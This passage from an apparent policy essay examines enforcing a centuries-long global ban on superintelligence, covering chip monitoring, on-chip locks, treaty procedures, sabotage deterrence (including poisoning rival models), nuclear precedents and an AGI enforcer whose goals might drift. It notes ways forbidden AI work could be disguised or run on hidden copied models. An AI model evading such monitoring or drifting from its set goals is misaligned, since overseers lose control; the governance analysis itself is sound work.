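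Scher and colleagues reply that limits can be narrow, and that most researchers will follow a clear law without close surveillance. Governments could start by restricting funding and publication, which would affect careers without requiring home searches. Automated checks could pass only suspected violations to a human. These are reasonable safeguards, but the research division can widen the categories of research it restricts, subject to the treaty's amendment procedures. A court outside the division, with judges who understand the science, should hear appeals. Even then, people would miss out on an unknown amount of knowledge they would have valued.

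The ban could also block research that might one day make it unnecessary. People who study how to control AI often need to train models, and a good result can make AI more capable. For example, developers began training models on human ratings partly to make them follow people's wishes, but a strict inspector would have prohibited this technique because it also made the models far more useful products.

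The exemptions in the MIRI draft can also cover safety evaluations. Researchers could still study existing models, and supervised sites could host riskier experiments. Joint safety work might strengthen an agreement. In Gan's example, voluntary cooperation lasts 18.9 months without joint safety work. It lasts 25.5 months if both countries do matching safety research that each can verify, because cooperation becomes more valuable to them. But results from old models may not apply to much more capable ones, so permitted research could go on for decades without settling whether superintelligence would be safe.

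### Rediscovery from neighbouring sciences

Closing one field does not stop people in other fields from reaching the same ideas. Several people independently worked out backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights, between the 1960s and the 1980s, and some of them were not studying AI. The chips that made large networks practical were first developed for video games. Over three centuries, neuroscientists will learn more about how brains learn, and mathematicians will find better ways to solve the equations that training depends on. Scher and colleagues want the option of restricting brain-inspired AI, detailed maps of the brain's connections, and fast genetic algorithms, which improve programs through a process like evolution. Each of these restrictions would affect people with no interest in building AGI.

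An idea from another field usually needs years of adaptation before it improves AI. A mathematician may publish a theorem that nobody tries on a large model, and the law would discourage people from trying it. The ban therefore has a good chance of delaying the use of such ideas in AI. But published theorems accumulate, and a violator in the 250th year of the ban could test two centuries of them in a few months. The slow official rate of progress would then be no guide to how fast a secret project could move.

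### When AI systems do the research

Interviews, job records and whistleblowers depend on people doing the research, so they would be much less effective once AI systems could do it instead.

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of how close developers were to a self-sustaining loop in 2026. By their calculation, the loop would require each one-point rise in a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the actual gain at about 9% since coding agents appeared, but think it has been rising. A ban that began at that level might contain the loop, especially if it also restricted chips, but the models that survived a disaster might be well past that level.

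Companies could still screen everything that a model reads and writes on monitored chips for signs of AI research, and chips could refuse to run unapproved models if engineers learned to make such locks secure. Scher also suggests keeping new models poor at AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of their training data. Watching AI systems this closely raises fewer moral objections than watching people. But a clever user can disguise forbidden work as something else, and none of these controls reaches a copied model on chips that inspectors haven't found.

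The same simple model of research effort gives an estimate of how much time would be lost by missing such a copy. Suppose a ban has cut effort to a tenth, and hidden AI systems then restore it to its old level. If they started on the first day, the time until sixteen H100s were enough would fall from 358 years to 113 in the middle row of the table, and from 67 years to 33 in the bottom row. If the hidden systems kept increasing the effort, the time could be even shorter.

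## Deterring and stopping violators

Finding a violation achieves little unless somebody then stops it. The police can arrest a researcher or close a company, but they cannot arrest a government with nuclear weapons, so the possible responses range from criminal trials to air strikes.

### From prosecution to force

Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, individuals and companies would be dealt with under national law. Each member would need an agency that penalises restricted research severely enough to deter it. One precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which backed its secrecy rules with fines and prison. They also suggest that governments might extend the concept of crimes against humanity to cover deliberate attempts to build superintelligence, which could help other countries prosecute researchers who flee abroad.

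A rich company might treat a fine as a business expense, so governments could also seize its chips, bar it from monitored data centres and prosecute its directors.

Under the draft, a member state that suspects another of a violation first notifies it. The suspect then has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can call for an inspection, and the suspect must open the site within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, demand that the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres.

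Outside emergencies, members should try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before they use force. A member that attacks would have to announce its target, its reasons and what would make it stop. It could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government, and the other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured attack.

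The peaceful steps could take six days even if the council decided instantly. By then, a state with a million H100-equivalents could be halfway through a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and one with ten million could have finished it. The emergency exception would probably become the normal procedure against a large violator. Governments should agree beforehand on the evidence that would justify skipping the earlier steps, because they won't have time to argue about it during a breakout.

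### When an enforcer cheats

As the council's only initial members, the United States and China would each have a veto, so inspectors could not use this procedure to search a suspected site in either country without that country's consent. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty, since the draft doesn't suspend a member's vote in its own case.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule. An inspection that one member demands goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. On a council of two, nobody could stop an inspection that one member demanded of the other. A superpower could still refuse to admit the inspectors, but it would then be openly breaking the treaty instead of using a veto the treaty gave it.

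Scher and colleagues rely instead on the United States and China watching each other. Both would run their own verification programmes and receive all the information held by the treaty's technical body. Any member with credible evidence could take Protective Actions without waiting for the council, which would review them afterwards. But a council member that attacked could veto an unfavourable verdict. If either superpower cheated, the last resort would be an attack by the other, and a promise not to retaliate would be hard to keep after a missile strike.

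A member could also leave openly by giving 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still face attack if it worked towards superintelligence. A year is far longer than a breakout would take, so the treaty should require the member to give up its chips at the start of the notice period.

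Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft. Each superpower could hold a switch that permanently disabled the other's clusters, or several countries could jointly control on-chip locks. Governments could also put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them. These measures would let the enforcers stop a breakout without bombing anyone, although a violator would look for ways around them beforehand.

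### When cheating pays

Suppose that success would be worth *G* to a violator, that punishment would cost it *L*, and that *p* is the chance that others stop the project in time and punish it. On average, cheating gains the violator

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*.

This is negative, so that cheating does not pay, when

*p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

With *L* = 5, a prize of 10 requires a 67% chance of stopping and punishing the violator. A prize of 100 requires 95%.

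That chance depends on both detection and response. If inspectors find 96% of projects in time, governments must stop and punish about 99% of those to reach 95% overall. If inspectors find only 77%, governments can't reach 95%. Even if they stopped every project found, punished violators would have to lose about 30 instead of 5.

Increasing the punishment from 5 to 50 would lower the required chance from 95% to 67%. But punishment is limited by what the violator has to lose. A ruler who already expects to lose power has little left to lose, and may see a forbidden AI as the only way to survive.

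These calculations assume that the violator would benefit from success. Suppose instead that a leader thinks the system might destroy everyone, including its makers. The leader counts that outcome as a loss of 1,000 and an obedient system as a gain of 100.

| Leader's estimate of the chance of destruction | Average value of success | Chance of stopping and punishing needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
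| 0% | 100 | 95% |
| 5% | 45 | 90% |
| 8% | 12 | 71% |
| 10% | −10 | None |

A leader who put the danger at 10% would have no reason to build the system even if nobody was watching. Persuading a leader to raise that estimate from 5% to 10% would therefore deter them more than a tenfold increase in the punishment would. The exact threshold depends on the invented loss of 1,000, but any leader who is sure that the system would kill its makers would see nothing to gain from building it.

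*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies on this argument. It notes that even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has not used them against its enemies, because its leaders don't want to die. It concedes that a state might gamble if it believed the odds were a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but says the real danger is far greater. For leaders who remain unconvinced, it recommends that the major powers clearly warn that they would treat any attempt to build the banned AI as a threat to their own lives.

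However, leaders have to hold this belief about their own projects, because a government that trusts its own engineers more than its rivals' may still want to go first. Shared belief also works best when each government can verify that the others have stopped, and it will probably weaken as the disaster recedes into the past. The ban would still need penalties for leaders who never shared the belief or had lost it.

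### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. The attack prevented this, but it led to the secret uranium programme that inspectors missed for a decade. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded that Iraq had been drifting towards the option of a bomb before the raid, and that Saddam Hussein committed himself to a covert weapons programme after it.

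So the strike closed one route and probably increased Iraq's determination to find another. Dismantling the programme took Iraq's defeat in the 1991 war and then years of intrusive inspections. Military force later disrupted those inspections. The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed it for obstructing their work, and did not return for nearly four years.

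### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. When they demanded access to two suspected waste sites the next year, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended the withdrawal a day before this was due to take effect. In 1994 the American government considered bombing the reactor site at Yongbyon, but feared a war in which North Korean artillery could devastate Seoul.

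The two countries made a deal instead. North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two civilian reactors, which were never finished. The freeze lasted about eight years and ended after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working to enrich uranium. North Korea announced its final withdrawal in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006.

The UN Security Council responded to North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, with sanctions that it tightened over the next eleven years. The sanctions made the weapons programme more expensive, but North Korea had carried out six tests by the end of 2017. In 2024 Russia, which had voted for the sanctions, vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them. By then Russia was using North Korean shells in its war against Ukraine. A state that helped impose a punishment can therefore start protecting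 the violator years later.

### Iran

Governments have used nearly every response in the sequence against Iran. When the Security Council first imposed sanctions in 2006, Iran had a few hundred centrifuges for enriching uranium. By 2015 it had installed about 19,000. Sanctions did not stop the expansion, but they gave Iran a strong reason to negotiate.

Sabotage had less effect. Stuxnet, a computer program reportedly built by the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them within months. In April 2021, Iran blamed Israel for an explosion at its main enrichment plant. Two days later, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, its highest level yet and closer to the roughly 90% usually used in bombs.

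The 2015 nuclear agreement did more. According to the American government, it lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough uranium for a bomb from two or three months to about a year, and it required Iran to admit more inspectors. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits the following year.

In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and nine days later the United States joined in. American intelligence analysts estimated in an early assessment that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran responded by suspending cooperation with international inspectors, who lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. UN sanctions returned in September. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, in a much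 wider war.

In these cases, attacks on equipment delayed the work by months or years. If each strike delayed a violator by two years, and the violator always started again, a 300-year ban would require 150 successful strikes. The strikes also made the remaining work harder to see, which would be especially dangerous with AI because a hidden project might need to succeed only once. Negotiated limits lasted longer than the damage from sabotage, but they ended when one side believed it could do better without them.

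AI chips wear out, and a state without its own chip factories can't replace them the way Iran replaced its uranium centrifuges, which helps the enforcers. But the weights of a half-trained model fit on a portable drive, so a government that expected an attack could save its progress and resume elsewhere.

### Deterrence by mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states could restrain one another in this way even without a treaty, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim could still destroy the attacker.

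Under MAIM, each state would hold back from trying to dominate the others with superintelligence because it would expect them to disable its project first. They might begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a treaty would hold without the threat of force, but they don't intend the standoff to last for decades.

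*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds poisoning a rival's model and attacking its chip supply to the possible methods of sabotage. It suggests that rivals may threaten each other with sabotage by default if sabotage is easy enough. It also warns that this arrangement would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and disrupt it.

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* doubts that those conditions would hold. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, so a rival may never find an obvious moment to strike, and it may not know how capable a hidden system is. The attack may fail, or the victim may rebuild elsewhere. The threat to attack may also be a bluff, because American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and China's leaders might rather risk American domination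 than nuclear war.

Defenders of the proposal replied in the comments that states could agree on a clear limit, such as thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. They expected such a project to take months and be visible enough for rivals to disrupt. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned its lead in AI into an unbeatable advantage. If so, states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and the useful task is to make those threats less likely to start a war.

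A ban would answer several of the objections by setting a definite limit in FLOP, letting inspectors see most of the chips, and leaving a small number of known targets. Leaders who had given up AGI would also have a stronger motive to stop others. Barnett expects that governments worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules abroad.

Deterrence would still depend on other states recognising dangerous progress and interrupting it in time, an assumption that MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies. They could do this for a training run that needed 100,000 chips, but probably not for a copied model running on thirteen chips. One commenter who defended MAIM counts stealing a rival's weights as sabotage because it narrows the rival's lead, but under a ban the theft would create another dangerous copy.

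Data centres need strong defences to keep thieves away from the weights, but those defences also make mutual sabotage harder. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects were well protected against sabotage and cyberattack, rivals could stop them only with missiles, which it calls a dangerously unstable situation. Switches held by rival governments would suit a ban better than sabotage, because they could stop the chips without making the weights easier to steal.

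### Does enforcement need a police state?

The AI researcher Nora Belrose has warned that the global government needed to enforce an indefinite ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Others argue that a ban would eventually require a worldwide police state, because research would move to permissive countries and better methods would let people build AGI on a personal computer.

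Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to centralise chips, monitor training and track researchers. They reply that uncontrolled development is the greater threat to freedom, since a handful of people might control an obedient superintelligence. They note that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, controls exports, inspects nuclear plants and restricts nuclear publications. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency, and controls that several countries share.

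The comparison with an uncontrolled race is fair for a society choosing between a race and a ban. It is less reassuring about a ban lasting centuries, because each new government would inherit the surveillance powers. Even a 0.1% chance each year that someone used them to establish a tyranny would amount to a 26% chance over 300 years. Pointing to existing surveillance is also a poor way to defend more of it, since many people think governments already have too much.

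But a long prohibition doesn't always need extraordinary powers. American regulators approved no construction of new nuclear reactors between 1978 and 2012, and high costs and strict licensing were enough to cause this. Reactors are huge, expensive and easy to find. An AI ban could be enforced by similarly ordinary means as long as dangerous projects were also large.

| Smallest dangerous project | What officials would have to watch | Comparable intrusion |
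|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | Chip factories and perhaps a few hundred large data centres | Inspections of nuclear plants |
| 1,000 chips | Thousands of data centres | Safety inspections of factories |
| 16 chips | Server rooms in offices, laboratories and workshops | Searches of ordinary businesses and checks on what they buy |
| One gaming chip | Home computers | Monitoring software in every home |

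Enforcement would become more intrusive gradually at first. Barnett suggests that if people learned to train a dangerous model across many small sites, governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, reduce their permitted size, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. These measures would affect more innocent people than inspecting large data centres. If one consumer chip became enough to train a dangerous model, he thinks control through computing power would probably become infeasible.

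The better the ban held back research, the later officials would face that choice. The number of chips needed would drop from 100,000 to one in under 11 years if it kept falling threefold a year, but in about 225 years if it fell by 5% a year. Restricting a few thousand researchers could therefore spare billions of people from surveillance later, unless a dangerous model had already escaped.

The people who write the ban could limit how intrusive enforcement becomes while they still remember why they want a limit. They could forbid inspectors to monitor home computers, require a judge's approval for searches of small businesses, and let inspectors' powers lapse unless legislators renewed them. These limits would leave some violations undetected. If a dangerous system could ever run on a gaming chip, the ban would depend almost entirely on people not wanting to build such a system.

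## Maintaining the ban across generations

About a century after the disaster, nobody who remembers it will be alive. The people enforcing the ban will know the danger only from laws, lessons, monuments and stories. Researchers can partly test how well such knowledge guides behaviour by studying natural disasters that recur at intervals longer than a lifetime.

### Seven floods and 1,293 settlements

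Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019), in *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, studied 1,293 towns and villages founded in the Czech lands over nine centuries. They measured how high each settlement stood above the nearest watercourse and compared those founded before and after seven extreme floods of the river Vltava between 1118 and 1845. In the 25 years after a flood, which the researchers count as one generation, people built higher up than before. In the next 25 years, people built about as low as before the flood. The researchers found no further trend in the third and fourth generations.

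Fanta and colleagues conclude that the memory of a flood depended on living witnesses. Chronicles recorded the floods but don't seem to have affected where ordinary people built. Witnesses may have passed the story on badly, or the young may not have listened, and hearing about a flood stirs less emotion than living through one. The researchers think a warning fades unless it is repeated about once a generation.

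Where people settled, though, is only indirect evidence of what they remembered. Fanta and colleagues point out that a village needs water every day, while a great flood comes once in several generations. The grandchildren may have remembered the flood and still preferred to live near the river. Population growth in the later centuries also left less land that was safe from floods. People outside the Vltava basin moved uphill too, by even more. That would be odd unless many of the same floods had struck there, as the researchers think they did.

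People in the Vltava basin may also have learned something lasting, because the settlements they founded after floods stood higher as the centuries passed, especially from 1501 onwards. But later settlers may have moved into hillier country for other reasons, and some of the higher villages were still in flood zones. From the seventeenth to the nineteenth century, about 10–15% of new settlements were in such zones, even just after a great flood. Fanta and colleagues think people knew that they should build higher but not how high, because nobody had passed on where the flood zone ended.

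An AI ban would face a harder version of this problem. The gaps between the seven floods ranged from 61 to 224 years, and each flood created new witnesses. A successful ban would prevent a second disaster, so nothing would renew the memory except perhaps the occasional exposure of a secret project. A ban also couldn't work if one person in ten ignored the danger. But the study measured what people did when no inspectors stopped them from building by the river, so it is better evidence about how soon public support would weaken than about how soon a ban would fail.

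People may have gone back to the river because they had forgotten the floods, in which case better teaching would have helped. Or they may have remembered the floods but wanted the water, in which case only another source of water would have kept them away. The second explanation would be a reason to leave as much narrow AI in use as safety allows, so that people have less reason to want the banned kind.

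### How long constitutions and states last

A ban will need laws, and most laws depend on a constitution that may not last. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) counts 792 constitutional systems that began in independent states between 1789 and 2006. They lasted 17 years on average. Half had ended by the age of 18, and about 7% lasted less than two years. The American constitution, in force since 1789, is the oldest still in use. Sweden replaced its constitution in 1974 after 165 years.

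At that average, a country that wrote the ban into its constitution would have to carry it into about 17 new constitutions over 300 years. For the ban to have a 90% chance of surviving all 17 replacements, each one would need a 99.4% chance of keeping it. That may be possible, because new constitutions copy a good deal from old ones. Elkins and colleagues compared 92 features of each new text with those of its predecessor and found a correlation of 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect match. A clause that everybody takes for granted could be kept even when the rest of the constitution is replaced.

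Elkins and colleagues estimate that constitutions that were easy to amend had a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for those that were hard to amend. But an amendment can preserve a constitution while removing its most important rule. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia had their constitutions amended so that they could run again, which saved the documents but removed the limits on their terms. A ban's technical limits should therefore be easy to tighten, but its central prohibition should be hard to remove.

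Elkins and colleagues also explain how a constitution can restrain a ruler who has an army. Nobody wants to confront him alone, but if the text plainly defines a violation, each person can expect others to object at the same time. Governments would have the same difficulty confronting a superpower. This is another argument for a crude limit such as 10²⁴ FLOP, because governments could agree more easily on whether someone had crossed it than on what counts as AGI.

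States last longer than constitutions but may grow more fragile with age. *The vulnerability of aging states* analyses 324 premodern states from five millennia. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, their risk of ending rose steeply over the first two centuries and then levelled off, and some lasted for millennia. Constitutions seem to follow a different pattern. An extract from a book by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), puts their riskiest age at about fifteen, after which the risk slowly declines.

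Neither pattern necessarily applies to a ban. But a ban that has survived its dangerous early decades may still depend on states that are growing weaker. If two powers enforce it, both must survive or have successors that accept the duty.

### Very old institutions

Some religious and legal institutions are far older than any modern constitution. The papacy has lasted well over 1,500 years, Jewish communities have kept their dietary laws for more than two thousand, and a few clauses of the 1297 version of Magna Carta are still law in England. Researchers might study such cases to learn what helps institutions last.

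Institutions that last for centuries may simply have been lucky. Suppose that 10,000 institutions each have a 1% chance of ending in any year. After 500 years about 66 will remain, even though they were no sturdier than the rest. Someone who studied only those 66 would probably credit their survival to whatever they had in common, such as strict rules or remote buildings, without knowing how many of the vanished ones had the same features. The figures on constitutions and premodern states are better evidence than a list of ancient monasteries because they include the failures.

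An institution may also outlive its own prohibitions. In 1179 a council of the Catholic Church denied Christian burial to people notorious for lending money at interest. Over the following centuries theologians accepted one exception after another, including one for lenders who lost other income by lending. By the nineteenth century the Vatican was telling confessors not to trouble people who charged lawful interest. The Church abandoned the rule without having to announce it, and an authority enforcing an AI ban could do the same.

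### Ways to pass on a prohibition

Law is only one way of telling later generations what they must not do. The entries below are judgements rather than measurements.

| Method | What it passes on well | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Exact limits and penalties | Exemptions and reinterpretation |
| Professional norms | Judgement about new cases | A few respected members break ranks |
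| Schooling | The reasons, to nearly everyone | The disaster becomes one more date to learn |
| Commemoration | Some of the emotion, every year | The ceremony outlives its meaning |
| Taboo | Refusal that needs no argument | It misses new forms of the danger or spreads to harmless things |
| Religious command | A duty that can outlast states | Believers split, or obey only the wording |

People can keep commemorating an event long after they stop fearing a repeat of it. After Catholic plotters failed to blow up Parliament in 1605, its members ordered a yearly thanksgiving on 5 November. People in Britain still light bonfires on that date, but very few of them fear Catholic conspiracies. That fear had fed persecution, so its loss was welcome, but a ceremony for victims of an AI disaster could lose its meaning in the same way.

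Religious commands can cover machines that nobody foresaw, if trained people interpret them. Orthodox rabbis, for example, apply ancient rules about work on the Sabbath to electrical switches. Engineers have responded with lifts that stop at every floor, so that nobody has to press a button. In the same way, people could follow the wording of an AI ban and still build a system that causes the disaster the ban was meant to prevent.

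The Amish, a Christian group in North America, may be the closest living example of restraint about technology passed from parents to children. Most Amish congregations have refused electricity from the public grid for about a century. Members regularly review their rules and judge a device partly by what it would do to their community. Young people decide as adults whether to join, and most do. This shows that a community can keep turning down a useful technology that its neighbors use. But the Amish govern only themselves, and those who dislike the rules can leave, whereas a worldwide ban would have to bind people who never agreed to it and have nowhere else to go.

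No single method in the table would be enough. A taboo might keep the public hostile to AGI after the reasons for the ban no longer felt urgent, but it wouldn't help an inspector judge whether a new chip design was dangerous. It might also spread to useful medical software, which would make the ban do more harm, or discourage the research that inspectors need. A taboo would be safest as a supplement to laws that define what is banned and schools that explain it.

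### Warnings about nuclear waste

People have already tried to plan a warning that would last far longer than 300 years. In the early 1980s an American task force considered how to keep people from digging into buried nuclear waste for 10,000 years. Thomas Sebeok, a scholar of signs and communication, advised the group and set out his advice in *Pandora's Box* (Sebeok, 1982). He assumed that languages would change beyond recognition, as English has in a thousand years, and that symbols could lose their meaning too, so he wanted to repeat the warning in as many forms as possible, including words, pictures and emblems.

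Sebeok also proposed a relay. The first message would address only three generations. A second message beside it would ask people to renew the warning in about 250 years and to pass on the same request. Sebeok counted three generations as about a century, so the first message might become hard to read long before its renewal was due.

Sebeok's best-known proposal was an "atomic priesthood", a self-selecting committee of physicists, linguists, anthropologists and other experts who would know the truth about the nuclear waste. Everybody else would learn a legend and take part in a yearly ritual, so that superstition would keep them away from the site. He called this a "false trail". The folklore specialists he consulted could think of no precedent except the curses on Egyptian tombs, which failed to stop robbers. He also admitted that later generations might ignore the instructions. The priesthood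 was supposed to prevent that, perhaps with a veiled threat of supernatural punishment, but its own later members might ignore their instructions too. The task force left the idea out of its final report.

The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported more modest, practical recommendations to mark the sites on maps, store detailed documents in several places, and make the markers from materials nobody would want to steal.

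Keeping copies of the record in several countries and renewing it on a schedule would also suit an AI ban. A legend would suit it poorly, because an inspectorate that had lied about its reasons would lose its authority when somebody exposed the lie, and over centuries somebody probably would. A secretive, self-selecting body that controlled the world's most powerful chips would also be dangerous in itself.

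Warnings about nuclear waste and AGI differ in what people can safely forget. Nuclear waste stays dangerous whether or not anyone understands it, so the most likely victims are people who know nothing about it. AGI has to be built before it can do harm, so a society would be safer if it forgot how to build it but remembered why it shouldn't. Unfortunately, a vivid account of what the system did also shows how powerful it was, which can tempt people to build another. The public record should therefore describe the harm and the failed attempts at control in detail, but leave out how the system was built.

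### How inspectors stay competent

Inspectors need to retain some knowledge of the banned methods. In the 2000s, when the United States wanted to refurbish some of its nuclear warheads, it found that it could no longer make Fogbank, a secret material it had last produced in the 1980s. It had kept few records, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. Engineers later found that the original process had depended on an impurity whose importance nobody had recognised. An inspectorate could lose its expertise in about twenty years, as this well-funded weapons programme did.

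Inspectors could practise much of their work without breaking the ban. They would learn how chips, data and network traffic behave by training permitted models, and searching for mock illegal projects would keep them alert. They could also run tests on sixteen chips to learn what a violator could do with an unmonitored cluster, but a successful test would produce something dangerous.

It would be harder to judge what a secret project could do with 100,000 chips. Gundlach and colleagues found that some improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so small tests could miss them. Forty years into the ban, hardly anyone still working would have trained a model that large. One remedy would be a sealed laboratory where inspectors from several countries occasionally exceeded the limit. But dangerous material can escape from a laboratory. In 1978, a year after the last natural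 case of smallpox, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school died of the disease after the virus escaped from a laboratory there. For AGI, it would be wiser to keep detailed records of old training runs and accept some ignorance.

The specialists would be a risk too, because they would know best how to break the ban. Suppose there are always 500 of them, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of leaking something crucial. Over 300 years, the chance of at least one leak would be 78%. A leak wouldn't necessarily end the ban, since the recipient would still need chips, but dividing the most dangerous knowledge among several teams would be prudent.

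If specialists worked for 40 years each, maintaining a staff of 500 would take only 12 or 13 recruits a year. That is too few to sustain a university subject, so they would have to be trained in ordinary courses on permitted AI. They would also need a respectable career to return to if they left, because people running a secret project would want to hire bored experts with no prospects.

### Could an AGI enforce the ban?

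An AGI might avoid the loss of knowledge, fading commitment and changes of goal that affect human institutions. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that faithfully pursued almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. One of its examples is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. It mainly argues that this is feasible, and doesn't claim that it is likely or always desirable.

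Their argument has three steps:

1. *Preserve the goal.* A written law can't answer questions that its authors never considered. A stored AGI could learn in detail what its founders wanted and be consulted about new cases centuries later. Copies would protect it from damage. If each of five copies had an independent 1% chance of an error at a given point before the next check, the chance that most were wrong there would be about one in 100,000. With eleven copies it would be about one in two billion.

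2. *Pursue it faithfully.* AGI systems would do the work that officials, inspectors and soldiers do now. Their goals might drift as they learned, so the institution would regularly restore them to an earlier, tested state. It would also have systems with different experiences vote on hard decisions, and would consult a fresh copy of the original when the stakes were high.

3. *Prevent disruption.* If most of the world's economic and military powers set up the institution and armed it, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop any rival from emerging.

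Finnveden and colleagues are confident in the first and third steps but less certain of the second, because they can't identify and rule out every way an AGI's goals might drift. Nobody yet knows how to give an AGI the goals its makers intend, but they think an institution of this kind would need to solve only a fairly simple version of that problem. The system would need only human-level ability, it could be slow and expensive because it would have no competitors, and it could misjudge some borderline cases as long as it stopped the serious ones.

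The most durable enforcer of the ban would be a self-improving general AI, which the ban forbids. To build it, a society would have to do the research it had outlawed and then give the system more power than any government has had. A system with the wrong goals would bring about the disaster that the ban was meant to prevent, while knowing how to make such systems trustworthy would remove one of the main reasons for the ban.

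The strongest case for an AGI enforcer is that a society might learn to control human-level AGI long before it could control superintelligence, and could then use the first to prevent the second. But a human-level system could also do AI research, so anyone who stole a copy could start recursive self-improvement. Finnveden and colleagues would store copies all over the world to make the institution hard to destroy, but each storage site would be another place to steal one from.

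If nobody could overrule the enforcer, a mistake in the original ban might last for millions of years. Finnveden and colleagues warn that locking in bad values could be a catastrophe, and suggest that an institution might stay open to a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes. That would be much safer. But voters who could change the enforcer's instructions could also end the ban, so the ban would again depend on each generation's willingness to keep it.

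### What narrow AI could do instead

Finnveden and colleagues think it plausible that AI well below human level in some areas, or even the right combination of other technologies, could be enough for extreme stability, but they don't develop the idea far. The table lists the four reasons they give for why past governments were unstable. The last column is this section's assessment.

| Why past governments changed or fell | How an AGI enforcer could prevent it | What narrow AI could do |
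|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Dominate every rival | Warn of an attack |
| Ageing and death of leaders | Run copies that never age | Keep records and routine checks going |
| New technology or social change | Stop newcomers from using it to gain power | Little, since people would have to update the software |
| Internal rebellion | Replace the soldiers and officials who might rebel | Report tampering, until somebody switches it off |

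Narrow AI would be most useful for the dull parts of inspection. One program could compare chip registers with factory records, and another could search satellite images for new cooling equipment. Their accuracy would not decline after 400 false alarms, as a human inspector's might. Such programs could be trained well below the legal limit on training runs, and a thief would gain little by stealing one.

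Governments that used image-recognition programs to find illegal data centres would still need competent people. A program trained to recognise the data centres of 2026 might not recognise those of 2150, and officials who had relied on it for decades might not notice. If every country used the same program, a violator who learned what it missed could hide from all of them, so rival governments should build their own. Officials would also keep asking for improvements. A system that read company records, questioned employees and planned its own inspections would be more useful than an image scanner, but it would also be much closer to AGI, and the government would be tempted to exempt it from the ban.

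Software that reports a suspicious building also can't make a government send inspectors and risk a confrontation. If engineers can make simple on-chip locks secure, though, chips will stop working whenever officials neglect to renew their permission to run, and a violator can no longer just wait for inspectors to lose interest.

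## Resisting pressure to relax the ban

A legislature could repeal the ban even if inspectors and locks on chips stopped everyone who tried to break it. Governments often end prohibitions by a proper vote after years of argument. A century into an AI ban, people who wanted to end it could point to the wealth everyone was forgoing, a rival who might be getting ahead, or an epidemic that a more capable AI might help to end. They could also claim that scientists now understood what had gone wrong the first time.

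### How the case for repeal grows

The economic argument for lifting the ban gets stronger every year. If AGI raised the world's output by an extra 1% each year, output would be 64% higher with it than without it after 50 years, and 170% higher after 100. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could speed up growth far more than that. Voters may be less troubled by the loss than its size would warrant, because they can't see income that nobody earned, but companies that hoped to profit from repeal would keep reminding them of it.

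A rough model shows how the pressures combine. Suppose that just after the disaster people give the danger of AGI 20 times as much weight as its benefits. The weight they give the danger then halves every 25 years as memories fade, while the benefits they expect grow by 1% a year. The benefits overtake the danger after

ln 20 ÷ (ln 2 ÷ 25 + ln 1.01) years,

or about 80.

| Weight of danger relative to benefits at the start | Danger halves every | Benefits grow each year by | Years until benefits outweigh danger |
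|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 25 years | 1% | 80 |
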